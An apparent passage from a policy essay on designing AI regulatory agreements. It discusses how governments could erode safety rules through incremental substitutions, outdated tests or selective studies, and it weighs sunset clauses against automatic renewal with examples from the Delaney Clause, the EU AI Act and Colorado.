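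Governments could abuse the option to substitute measures by making many small swaps. Reviewers may not notice a substitute that gives up 5% of the remaining protection, but after five of them only about 77% of the original is left. Reviewers should therefore compare each substitute with the original measure as well as the latest one. A government could also drop the old duty before the new one exists. The EU has moved AI in machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules and ordered the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. Those requirements do not exist yet, but the old duties would not have applied before August 2028 either, so there is no gap unless the Commission is late.

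Negotiators could also list exceptions for new evidence, as Congress did for water pollution permits. Governments would then know in advance what they must prove, but the list would cover only the mistakes that its drafters foresaw. In 1962 Congress added an exception to the Delaney Clause for carcinogens in animal feed, as long as approved tests found no residue in the meat, but the exception did not cover cosmetic dyes or pesticides.

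The same exception shows how a government might cheat. The Justice Department's *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* concluded that the FDA did not have to switch to the best available test once it had approved another. An AI regulator with similar freedom could keep an outdated test because its country's models pass it. It could also commission several studies and publish only the favourable one. An AI agreement should let other parties propose better tests and require governments to register studies before they begin. It should also accept evidence that a rule is too weak on the same terms as evidence that it is too strict.

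A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, so the rule's end does not depend on the government deciding to act. A compulsory review before that date would have helped with the Delaney Clause, because Flemming's promise to return to Congress had no deadline. The colour clause is still in force more than sixty years later.

But a sunset clause also helps anyone who wants the rule to disappear, since they only have to block a vote to renew it. Colorado's legislators could not agree on a revision in 2025, and if the act had been due to expire that year, it would have lapsed. Some of the Commission's powers under the EU's AI Act have the opposite default. They last five years and renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, and the Commission must report on them at least nine months before each period ends.

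Automatic renewal can be abused too, because a government that likes a useless rule can treat the review as a formality. For safety rules, this is the smaller danger as long as lawmakers are allowed to loosen them after the review. An AI agreement could require an independent report every two years, keep each rule in force until lawmakers vote to change it, and suspend the progression duty for any requirement that the report finds useless or harmful. Lobbyists would then target the people who write the report, so governments should not be able to appoint all of them.
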